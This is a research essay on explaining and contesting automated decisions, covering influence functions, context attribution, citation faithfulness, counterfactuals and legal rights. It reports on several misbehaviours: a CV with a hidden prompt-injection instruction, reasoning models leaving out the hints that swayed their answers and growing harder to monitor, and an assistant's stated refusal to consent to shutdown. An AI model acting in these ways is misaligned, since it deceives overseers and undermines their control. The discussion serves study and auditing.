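Influence functions are more useful to the people who maintain a model. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails marked as spam or legitimate and reversed the label on a random 10%. They ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same email, then simulated a person checking them in that order and correcting any wrong labels. This found the errors faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model predicted worst. The advantage may not hold everywhere, since Nautival's test on mislabelled examples showed none.

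Credit data contain similar mistakes. If a bureau puts a stranger's default into the file of someone who repaid, and a lender trains a model on that file, the model learns from a false outcome. In the model with 1,000 past applicants, correcting one such label lowers the applicant's predicted risk by 0.1 percentage points. Ten corrections would lower it to 19%, and the lender would no longer refuse her. She couldn't find those errors, but the lender could, and every later applicant would benefit from the corrections.

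The hospital example suggests that influence scores can also help identify decisions that rest on very few records. Most training data contain groups with very few members, and a lender may not know which of its decisions depend on them. If a handful of past cases dominate the influence scores for a refused applicant, the lender can check whether those cases are typical, collect more data or send similar applications to an employee. The scores don't have to predict the exact result of retraining for this purpose, as long as they are good enough to lead someone to records like those of the four children.

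## What if the decision was made by a language model reading a file?

Instead of using a points table, a lender could give the applicant's documents to a language model and ask it to recommend approval or refusal. The model would receive the phone bill itself, with the debtor's address printed on it, so an explanation could in principle identify the exact record the applicant needs to dispute.

Public agencies have started to use AI this way, though usually to advise staff. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency contracted with Google for a system that reads the transcript of a benefits appeal and drafts a recommendation, which a human referee reviews. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was using a system called "whitemail" to read claimants' letters and pick out those who might need help soonest.

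A fixed list of features limits what can affect a score. A file also contains names, letterheads and spelling mistakes, any of which might affect the language model's recommendation. *Context attribution* is the attempt to find out which passages affected it.

### How ContextCite works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. One can therefore work out how likely the model was to give a particular answer to any version of a file. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to attribute an answer in five steps:

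1. Split the file into passages, usually sentences.
2. Make random copies of the file, deleting each passage with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability $p$ that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suit a straight-line fit better than probabilities do.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which passages are in the copy.
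5. Read off each passage's weight as its attribution score.

The fit in step 4 minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ contains passage $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is the passage's weight and $b$ is a constant. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This is close to LIME, with passages as the inputs and every copy weighted equally.

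Suppose the applicant's three records are three passages in the file. The model recommends refusal with a probability of 95% if the file contains the missed payment (A), the stranger's phone bill (B) or both, and 5% if it contains neither. The card near its limit (C) makes no difference. The log odds of refusal are therefore 2.94 with A or B and −2.94 without them. Fitted to all eight possible copies of the file with no penalty, the weights are 2.94 for A, 2.94 for B and 0 for C.

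That is a better answer than she would get from deleting one passage at a time, which gives all three a score of zero. But the linear model's predictions are still wrong in a way that matters to her:

| Passages removed | Actual probability of refusal | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% |
| A | 95% | 81% |
| B | 95% | 81% |
| A and B | 5% | 19% |

She would expect some benefit from getting the phone bill removed, and there would be none.

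The weights, like Shapley shares of the outcome, would be the same if the model recommended refusal only when both passages were present. For example, a payslip and a doctor's note in a benefits claim might look harmless separately but contradict each other. To tell these two situations apart, someone has to run the model without A, without B and without both.

Repetition causes a worse problem, and case files are full of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear fit may fail when many passages contain the same information. If five passages mention the same debt and any one of them is enough for a refusal, each matters only in the one-sixteenth of copies that lack the other four, and its weight falls to 0.37. With 32 random copies, there is a 36% chance that none lacks all five passages, and the debt would then appear to have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing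 the fit on a few extra copies, but those might not include one that lacks all five either. Treating all the passages about one debt as a single passage would work better, if someone has found them all.

### Test results and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The models answered questions about Wikipedia articles or summarised news. The researchers deleted the passages with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They also calculated the linear datamodeling score, with passages in place of training examples. With only 32 copies, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting each passage in turn and looking for passages that resembled the answer.

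So few copies are enough because most answers depended on only a handful of sentences. The number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of passages and $k$ is the number that affect the answer. A recommendation about a person may require more copies, because a caseworker's file could contain dozens of remarks that each count slightly against the claimant. None of the three datasets involved a decision about a person.

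An attribution with 32 copies takes 32 times as much computation as the original answer, which is a small fraction of what MAGIC requires. A lender could also run the copies at the same time, and only for people who ask.

Employers also have a reason to use the method, because a job applicant can hide an instruction in her CV telling the model to recommend her. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite gave them the highest score. ContextCite did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and for 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

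### Cheaper methods

As a language model writes, it calculates *attention weights*, which control how much information each new token takes from each earlier one. Adding up the weights on a passage gives an estimate of its importance with almost no extra computation. In the ContextCite tests, this method did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a more reliable way to use them. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own weights, and some are much more informative than others. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores passage $i$ as

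$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the head's attention to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A developer chooses the coefficients once for each model, by deleting random passages from a set of training examples and fitting the scores to the results. Explaining a new answer then requires no deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete passages for every answer, and was several times more efficient. It does require access to the model's internal calculations, which a lender that rents a model from an AI company usually doesn't have.

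Researchers have also tried storing and reusing parts of the calculation, testing large sections before small ones, and using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists these approaches and studies how many model runs it takes to estimate, with a mathematical guarantee, the effect of deleting each passage on its own. For our applicant, deleting either adverse mark on its own has no effect.

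A passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that the methods it evaluated can't distinguish this case from one where the passage is irrelevant. This is unlikely to hide an ordinary person's phone bill, which probably wasn't in the training data, but it could hide a clause in the lender's policy that repeats common banking practice. The low score would be accurate, since the model would have refused her without the clause, but she wouldn't learn which rule she failed to meet.

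### When the reasons come before the recommendation

Language models often write out their reasons before making a recommendation. Suppose the model writes "The applicant has an unpaid debt", followed by "I recommend refusal". ContextCite can attribute the second sentence separately, but it keeps the first one in place while deleting passages from the file. The model's own text still mentions the debt, so deleting the phone bill may appear to have no effect on the recommendation.

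AT2 can attribute a conclusion to parts of the model's earlier reasoning, and one could then attribute those parts to the file, though errors could build up over the two steps. The alternative is to delete a passage from the file and have the model start again. That measures the passage's effect on the whole process, but the results also depend on chance because the model writes new reasons each time.

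Most systems choose each token partly at random, so a model can recommend refusal on one run and approval on the next. Suppose it refuses the applicant in 60% of runs with the phone bill in the file and 40% of runs without it. If she is refused, then approved on a single rerun without the bill, that shows very little about the bill's effect, because 40% of reruns with the bill would also have ended in approval. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 95 runs with the bill and 95 without it.

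A lender can remove this randomness by making the model always pick the most probable token, so that the same file always produces the same recommendation. If the applicant is close to the dividing line, though, a trivial change to the file, such as a reworded sentence, might still reverse the result.

### Citations written by the model

A lender could avoid all these calculations by telling the model to cite a document for each statement it makes. Many systems already produce such citations. Readers can check whether the cited document supports the statement, but not whether the model relied on that document.

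*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, so their citations can be faithful only by luck. Systems that write the answer and citations together may do something similar, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*.

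They tested this on Command R+, a model designed to answer questions from documents. After it had answered a question, they copied a few words from a statement it had cited a source for, pasted them into another document, and ran the model again. The added words gave no new information, so the citation should not have changed. When the researchers could find the old statement in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases for random documents, 57% for documents it had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

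In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary.

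For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the pasted words, the model cited these somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that were already in the citations. The 79% to 90% rate with the pasted words is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret. That objection doesn't apply to their 57%, and the gap between 57% and Khan and Bhuyan's rates could come from the different models or counting methods.

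Both experiments show that a citation can be based on matching words. They don't show that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have used the article about Heath Ledger the first time. Even the lower rates are too high for a refusal letter. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. Overall, two did about as well as the original and one did slightly worse, so citations probably won't become much more faithful just because answers become more accurate.

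Even a faithful citation could name only the missed payment and leave out the stranger's bill, as a single abductive explanation could.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A lender might treat this passage as a record of how the model reached its recommendation and copy the main points into a letter to the applicant. Regulation B requires the reasons in that letter to be accurate, so it matters whether the written reasoning leaves anything out.

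In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In one experiment, they gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% over a set of 13 tasks. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now very old, and their developers had not specifically trained them to reason before answering.

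Anthropic tested models with that training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a professor's opinion. When the model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more honest.

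OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported more encouraging results from 13 evaluations. Some of them changed one item in a model's input and tested whether a second model could identify from the reasoning what had made the difference. OpenAI concluded that most leading models were "fairly monitorable", and that reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. The reasoning revealed more when models were set to reason for longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because OpenAI compared different settings and Anthropic compared individual answers.

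OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The models' reasoning about these questions contained useful additional information, but their answers to the user contained less of it. An applicant who asks a lender's chatbot why it refused her would normally see only the answer, so she may miss some of that information.

The lender may not have the full reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI companies offer their customers, found that OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original text. Some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default.

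Whether a factor appears in a model's written reasoning depends partly on how hard the factor is to use. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, by Dhoot, describes tests on eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their reasoning when a hint required real computation. A calculation of whether the applicant could afford the repayments would therefore be more likely to appear than a reaction to one adverse mark, which needs no working out.

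That protection is getting weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that had become better at predicting text in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Later training could also make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining.

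The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute is mainly concerned with catching AI agents that misbehave, but a lender that relies on written reasoning to explain refusals has the same problem. If the reasoning mentions the phone bill, the bill is worth investigating, but it may have counted against her even if the reasoning leaves it out.

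### Names and other traits

A lender can keep an applicant's name out of a scoring model by not making it a feature, but a language model is given a file that may have her name on every page. Deleting one sentence leaves the name everywhere else, so ContextCite would probably give it little weight, just as it undervalues a debt mentioned five times. The model is also unlikely to cite the name as a reason for its decision.

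In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several leading models on hiring decisions, using CVs with names that suggested different races and genders. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models' interview recommendation rates differed by up to 12%, generally in favour of Black and female applicants, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this.

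The right test is to change the name throughout the file and run the model many times on each version. If her real name raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 55%, it would take nearly 1,600 runs of each version to detect the effect reliably. An employer or lender could do that, but an applicant without access to the system could not. Even then, the test would only measure probabilities. If her name never prevents a refusal, it made the difference in about one of every eleven refusals, and neither the file nor the model's answer would show whether hers was one of them.

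## Does knowing the data behind a decision help a person overturn it?

A loan applicant who learns which records counted against her can change her circumstances, for example by paying down a credit card, and apply again. Researchers call this *recourse*. She can also *contest* the refusal by arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. Proving that a phone bill in her records belongs to a stranger is a step towards contesting the refusal.

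In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that recourse and contestation call for different information. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as sound and looks for something she can change. Someone contesting a decision suspects an error, and her best evidence often concerns something she can't change, such as her race or age. She also can't count on the lender's help, because it may not want her to find its mistakes. Huang and Grote ask only that the information show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, though overturning the decision may take more.

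### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that counterfactual explanations could serve both purposes. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "you would have received the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". This doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

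To find such a change, a program keeps the trained model $f$ fixed and searches for an altered file $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the real file, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance between the real and altered files. The first term penalises an altered file whose output differs from $y'$, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

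The answer depends on how one measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies between people. This measure tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

They tested it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted a below-average result. With an ordinary squared distance, the search found that the network would have predicted an average result if the student had been white, with an exam score of 28.9 and an impossible grade average of 5.3. With the suggested distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and race again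 changed to white.

If a counterfactual has to change someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. Race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, race never appeared in the explanations for white students, even though they came from the same network.

The smallest change that gets our applicant the loan is to remove both adverse marks, which is a good answer. If the threshold were 620 instead of 650, removing the card record alone would be enough, and a search that counts changed records would return that one change instead of the two needed to remove the marks. That is sound advice for her next application, but it would never lead her to the phone bill.

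Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which would reduce this problem. They also observe that the GDPR does not require an organisation to say which records most influenced a decision, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items for mistakes.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Of the kinds of faulty decision that Huang and Grote consider, counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to justify a challenge. But a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, so one has to test combinations of characteristics. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that an employer is not allowed to consider, there are 1,023 ways to change at least one.

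Sometimes a counterfactual is not enough to overturn a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. He could have used a counterfactual to show that he would have got an interview if his test results had been better. He would still have had to show that his illness explained the results and did not affect his work, which he could not have established by querying the model.

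A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. A counterfactual about his diet would reveal the flaw in the prediction only to someone with the relevant medical knowledge.

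They find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in the data. A mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio would discover the mistake only if the explanation happened to mention that ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the data and ask whether they are correct. Showing the data would also reveal the error with the phone bill, which the applicant would recognise as a stranger's as soon as she saw it.

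### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, which depends on their definitions of a wrong decision. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches $y$. Since nobody knows $y$ in advance, lenders accept people whose probability of repaying is above a threshold $\tau$. If $p(x)$ is the true probability for people with her true feature values, the *epistemically correct* decision is

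$$d(x) = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, uses the model's estimate and the values on file. She can contest it on normative grounds if it differs from $y$, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from $d(x)$. Both challenges rely on the lender's own policy, so she doesn't have to argue that the threshold is unfair.

In 2018 Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people contest decisions when combined with intuitions about what a sensible decision looks like. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea mathematically, on the generous assumption that the intuitions are correct:

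| Intuition | Explanation that conflicts with it | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual very close to the person's own file | A decision somewhere nearby is wrong |
| A higher income should not, by itself, lower a person's chances | A negative LIME coefficient for income | A probability estimate somewhere nearby is wrong |
| Certain facts are sufficient for a yes | An *anchor*, a rule under which the model almost always answers no | A decision somewhere nearby is wrong |

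"Nearby" means within a chosen distance of the person's feature values. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the mistake may be accepting the larger one, though she might well conclude that it was refusing hers.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true probability of repayment equals a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, and the lender should accept everyone above 0.5. Its model instead accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses a person at 0.20 and accepts one at 0.26. These decisions are inconsistent, but the model was right to refuse the first person and should have refused the second too.

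LIME proves even less. Near $x = 0.6$, the same model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would accurately report the model's wrong direction, yet the model correctly accepts everyone in that neighbourhood. The theorem also requires LIME's line to fit closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance the suspicious feature contributes to the line.

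The argument about anchors is less convincing. In the counterexample, the person falls outside the intuition's range. If a correct intuition did cover her and implied a yes, a refusal would be wrong by definition. But the anchor would add nothing to her case, because the intuition and the refusal would already prove the error.

These theorems concern evidence for reversing a decision, so they are compatible with Huang and Grote's lower standard for reviewing one. A lender that refuses a loan of 1,344 but would grant one of 1,382 should at least review the file. But most models make errors somewhere, so such a conflict is weak evidence that any particular refusal was wrong.

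### Conflicting predictions from equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that they think can justify reversal, starting with *predictive multiplicity*, in which about equally accurate models from the same training process disagree about a person. For a person whose data are correct, they prove that

$$P(\hat d \neq d) \geq \min\{P(\hat d = 1),\, P(\hat d = 0)\},$$

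where the probabilities are over models drawn at random from that process. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is right.

If refusal was the right answer, the 30 models that accepted her were wrong, and the lender didn't use any of them. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The argument is strongest when the models divide almost evenly, because the lender then has little reason to trust one model's answer over another's. Agreement between the models doesn't prove them correct, since all 100 could rely on the same false record.

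### Wrong feature values

The theorem on false data assumes that the lender's model is epistemically correct, which the lender can hardly deny without rejecting its own model. Under this assumption, if a person proves that her true feature values differ from those on file, and the model would have decided differently on the true values, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. One such error that Freiesleben and colleagues consider is a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

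The phone bill in the applicant's file, which is a stranger's debt, is almost exactly that kind of error, but it does not meet the theorem's conditions because the lender would still refuse her without it. Her feature values are also all correct, since the missed payment alone makes "any adverse mark" a "yes". The theorem therefore gives her no ground for reversal.

As far as reversal is concerned, this result is reasonable, because the lender would have refused her on an accurate file too. But if she can also show that the payment was late because her bank's system failed, and that it should not count as an adverse mark, she scores 670 without the two records and gets the loan. The lender has to consider her objections together, because neither correction changes the result on its own, and it could dismiss both if it considered them one at a time.

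Even if she doesn't get this loan, she can ask for the bill to be corrected. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected without showing that the error changed a decision.

### Evidence the model left out

*Overruling evidence* is information that the model did not use and that would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating could produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues rely here on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

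They also present a theorem that if a lender has the best possible model both with and without some extra evidence, using the evidence does not increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this is guaranteed only for a threshold of one half. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and everyone in a group has an 85% chance. It accepts them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half the group has a 95% chance and the other half a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 40% of its decisions are wrong.

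An 80% threshold implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower. At that ratio, the evidence still benefits the lender, but it may not reduce the number of people mistakenly refused.

The lender's model has no input for a letter from the applicant's bank, so the applicant has to convince an employee that the letter matters and show how much. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation.

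### Letting people query the model

A person who wants to know whether a false value affected a decision needs to see what the model returns for the correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would allow this. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right to make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. If a change that shouldn't matter turned a refusal into an acceptance, the organisation would have to justify the difference.

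Our applicant would need three queries: one without the missed payment, one without the phone bill and one without either. If she tested only the bill, she would see no change and might give up. If the system accepted features instead of records, she could set "any adverse mark" to "no", see a score of 670, and wrongly conclude that correcting the bill would get her the loan. Longer files are harder to search. A file with 23 accounts contains 253 pairs, so 50 queries would not cover them all. An applicant could instead remove every doubtful record at once and then restore them one by one.

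Lenders have reasons to resist. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that query access may expose trade secrets, and that training several equally good models and answering new evidence would be expensive. Huang and Grote warn that someone with enough queries could reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Limiting queries reduces both risks but also makes errors harder to find. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose what to test, which adds to the cost. A dishonest company could also make its test system behave better than the real one, so Stewart recommends unannounced tests by regulators.

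Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions at all. This argument is more persuasive for decisions about mortgages than for decisions about phone contracts at ten euros a month.

They also argue that the GDPR may already give people access to this evidence. They read the right to express one's point of view in Article 22(3) as covering the submission of new facts, and they think the right to an explanation could include query access and information about conflicting models. They cite Recital 71, under which controllers should correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors.

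The reading is strongest for new facts, where it rests on Article 22(3), which is binding. It is weaker for conflicting models, where it relies heavily on a recital, which is not binding. Query access falls between the two. The Court of Justice suggested that a controller might describe the effect of varying a person's data, but it did not give that person the right to choose the variations.

### Explanation or justification

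Some philosophers defend explanation on broader grounds. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to it because they need it for informed self-advocacy, which includes contesting decisions. Huang and Grote summarise the objections to such a right. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that it would require more transparency from algorithms than we expect from other institutions. Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that most people have the knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations, and would prefer independent bodies to establish that a model is safe, as such bodies do for medicines.

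The objection about expertise is a good argument against a table of Shapley values, but nobody needs statistics to understand that a particular phone bill is on her file. Independent approval wouldn't catch an error in that bill, because the error is in one person's data and not in the model. Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives leave individuals with no active part in defending their interests.

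Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that lenders should give a justification as well as a technical explanation. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons that support it. We ask a judge for the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not for the pattern of neurons that fired during the case. A lender should likewise set out the facts and the legal and contractual rules behind a refusal. Górski reads the Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation as including this justification, and thinks that even the full source code would not give a borrower information she could act on.

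A justification would give the applicant something specific to dispute, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the result. Her lender could justify the refusal by citing the missed payment, which did happen, without mentioning the phone bill. She could notice the omission only if she had an accurate account of what the system used.

Leonelli's proposed Bayesian network would narrow this gap. In his example of a benefits system, a claimant could challenge the step about her income or residency. He argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation, by contrast, is only challenging an approximation of the model.

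### Studies of people and cases

Direct evidence from people who appeal decisions about themselves is scarce, but related experiments give reason for caution. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants used models to estimate apartment prices. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

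*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared a conventional explanation with an "evaluative" format, meant to present evidence for and against each option. Participants reporting illegal online content lost the most accuracy when the AI's advice was nearly right, and the least when it was outside the scope of the case. The evaluative format did not reduce excessive removals when the advice was too broad. When the advice was correct, the format made people about 14% slower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A stranger's debt under the applicant's own name could be similarly hard to spot because it looks nearly right.

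Explanations can make a process seem fairer without helping anyone find an error. In a study of 267 people who considered loan decisions, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant, and that the ability to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either.

The closest evidence on successful challenges is Stewart's analysis of 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. Success included settlements of $50,000 or more. For challengers with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% regardless of the quality of the organisation's explanation. All four cases with a detailed explanation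 but no access failed.

These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to take cases they expect to win, and claimants with strong cases may obtain evidence more easily. Stewart also coded every case alone. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the coding of access partly measures how strong their case already was. The sample also leaves out people who never made a formal challenge, which could easily include an applicant with a disputed phone bill.

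## What can attribution methods offer auditors of larger models?

An auditor, who examines a system for a regulator, its developer or the public, usually asks about thousands of decisions, whereas a refused applicant asks about one. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a lender's language model refuses people with foreign names more often and, if so, what in its training caused this. She may also see the model's internal calculations and training data, which no applicant could expect.

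An auditor can therefore use fairly imprecise methods. Suppose a method picks which of two datasets taught a model to refuse certain people, and it is right 60% of the time. For one refusal, that is hardly better than a coin toss. Over 100 refusals, if the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that most of its answers will identify the right dataset. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. If the method favours short texts whatever their effect, a larger sample will only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

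For a language model, a training example is a passage of text or a sample conversation. Pretraining uses up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. *Post-training* then uses far smaller collections of sample conversations and ratings to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

### Scaling up influence functions

The influence formula requires the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that matrix would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced it with a structured approximation called EK-FAC, which works in three steps:

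1. Ignore interactions between the model's layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is an input to the layer multiplied by a gradient at its output. Treat these two quantities as statistically independent. The layer's matrix $G$ is then roughly a product of two much smaller matrices, $P$ for the inputs and $Q$ for the output gradients, and one can invert them separately:

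$$G \approx P \otimes Q, \qquad (P \otimes Q)^{-1} = P^{-1} \otimes Q^{-1}.$$

3. Use real data to correct the scale of the approximation in each of its main directions.

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while $P$ and $Q$ together have two million.

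EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster when there were many answers to explain. But Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy against the PBRF, the slightly adjusted model that influence functions actually estimate, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They also had to calculate a gradient for every training text they considered. They reused each gradient for dozens of answers and scanned at least 10 million passages, but this was only a fraction of the training data.

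"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" covers four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One test looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top texts merely shared words with the answer. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared the answer's theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

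Influence was spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. For the largest model, few passages would have raised an answer's probability by more than about a tenth if added to the training data again. An auditor should therefore look for a kind of text that led to the behaviour, rather than expect to find a single passage responsible for it.

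This work is old and covered only pretraining. The assistant that wrote many of the answers was also larger than any of the four models, so the texts may not explain why it gave those answers.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the model

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire pretraining set of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the components that all questions of the same type share, and scales the result to a standard length. It then scores each passage by how similar its compressed gradient is to that of the model's answer. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes, but a developer has to calculate them only once.

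Researchers tested a model with 8 billion parameters on about 5,400 facts, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten highest-scoring passages stated it. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
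|---|---|---|
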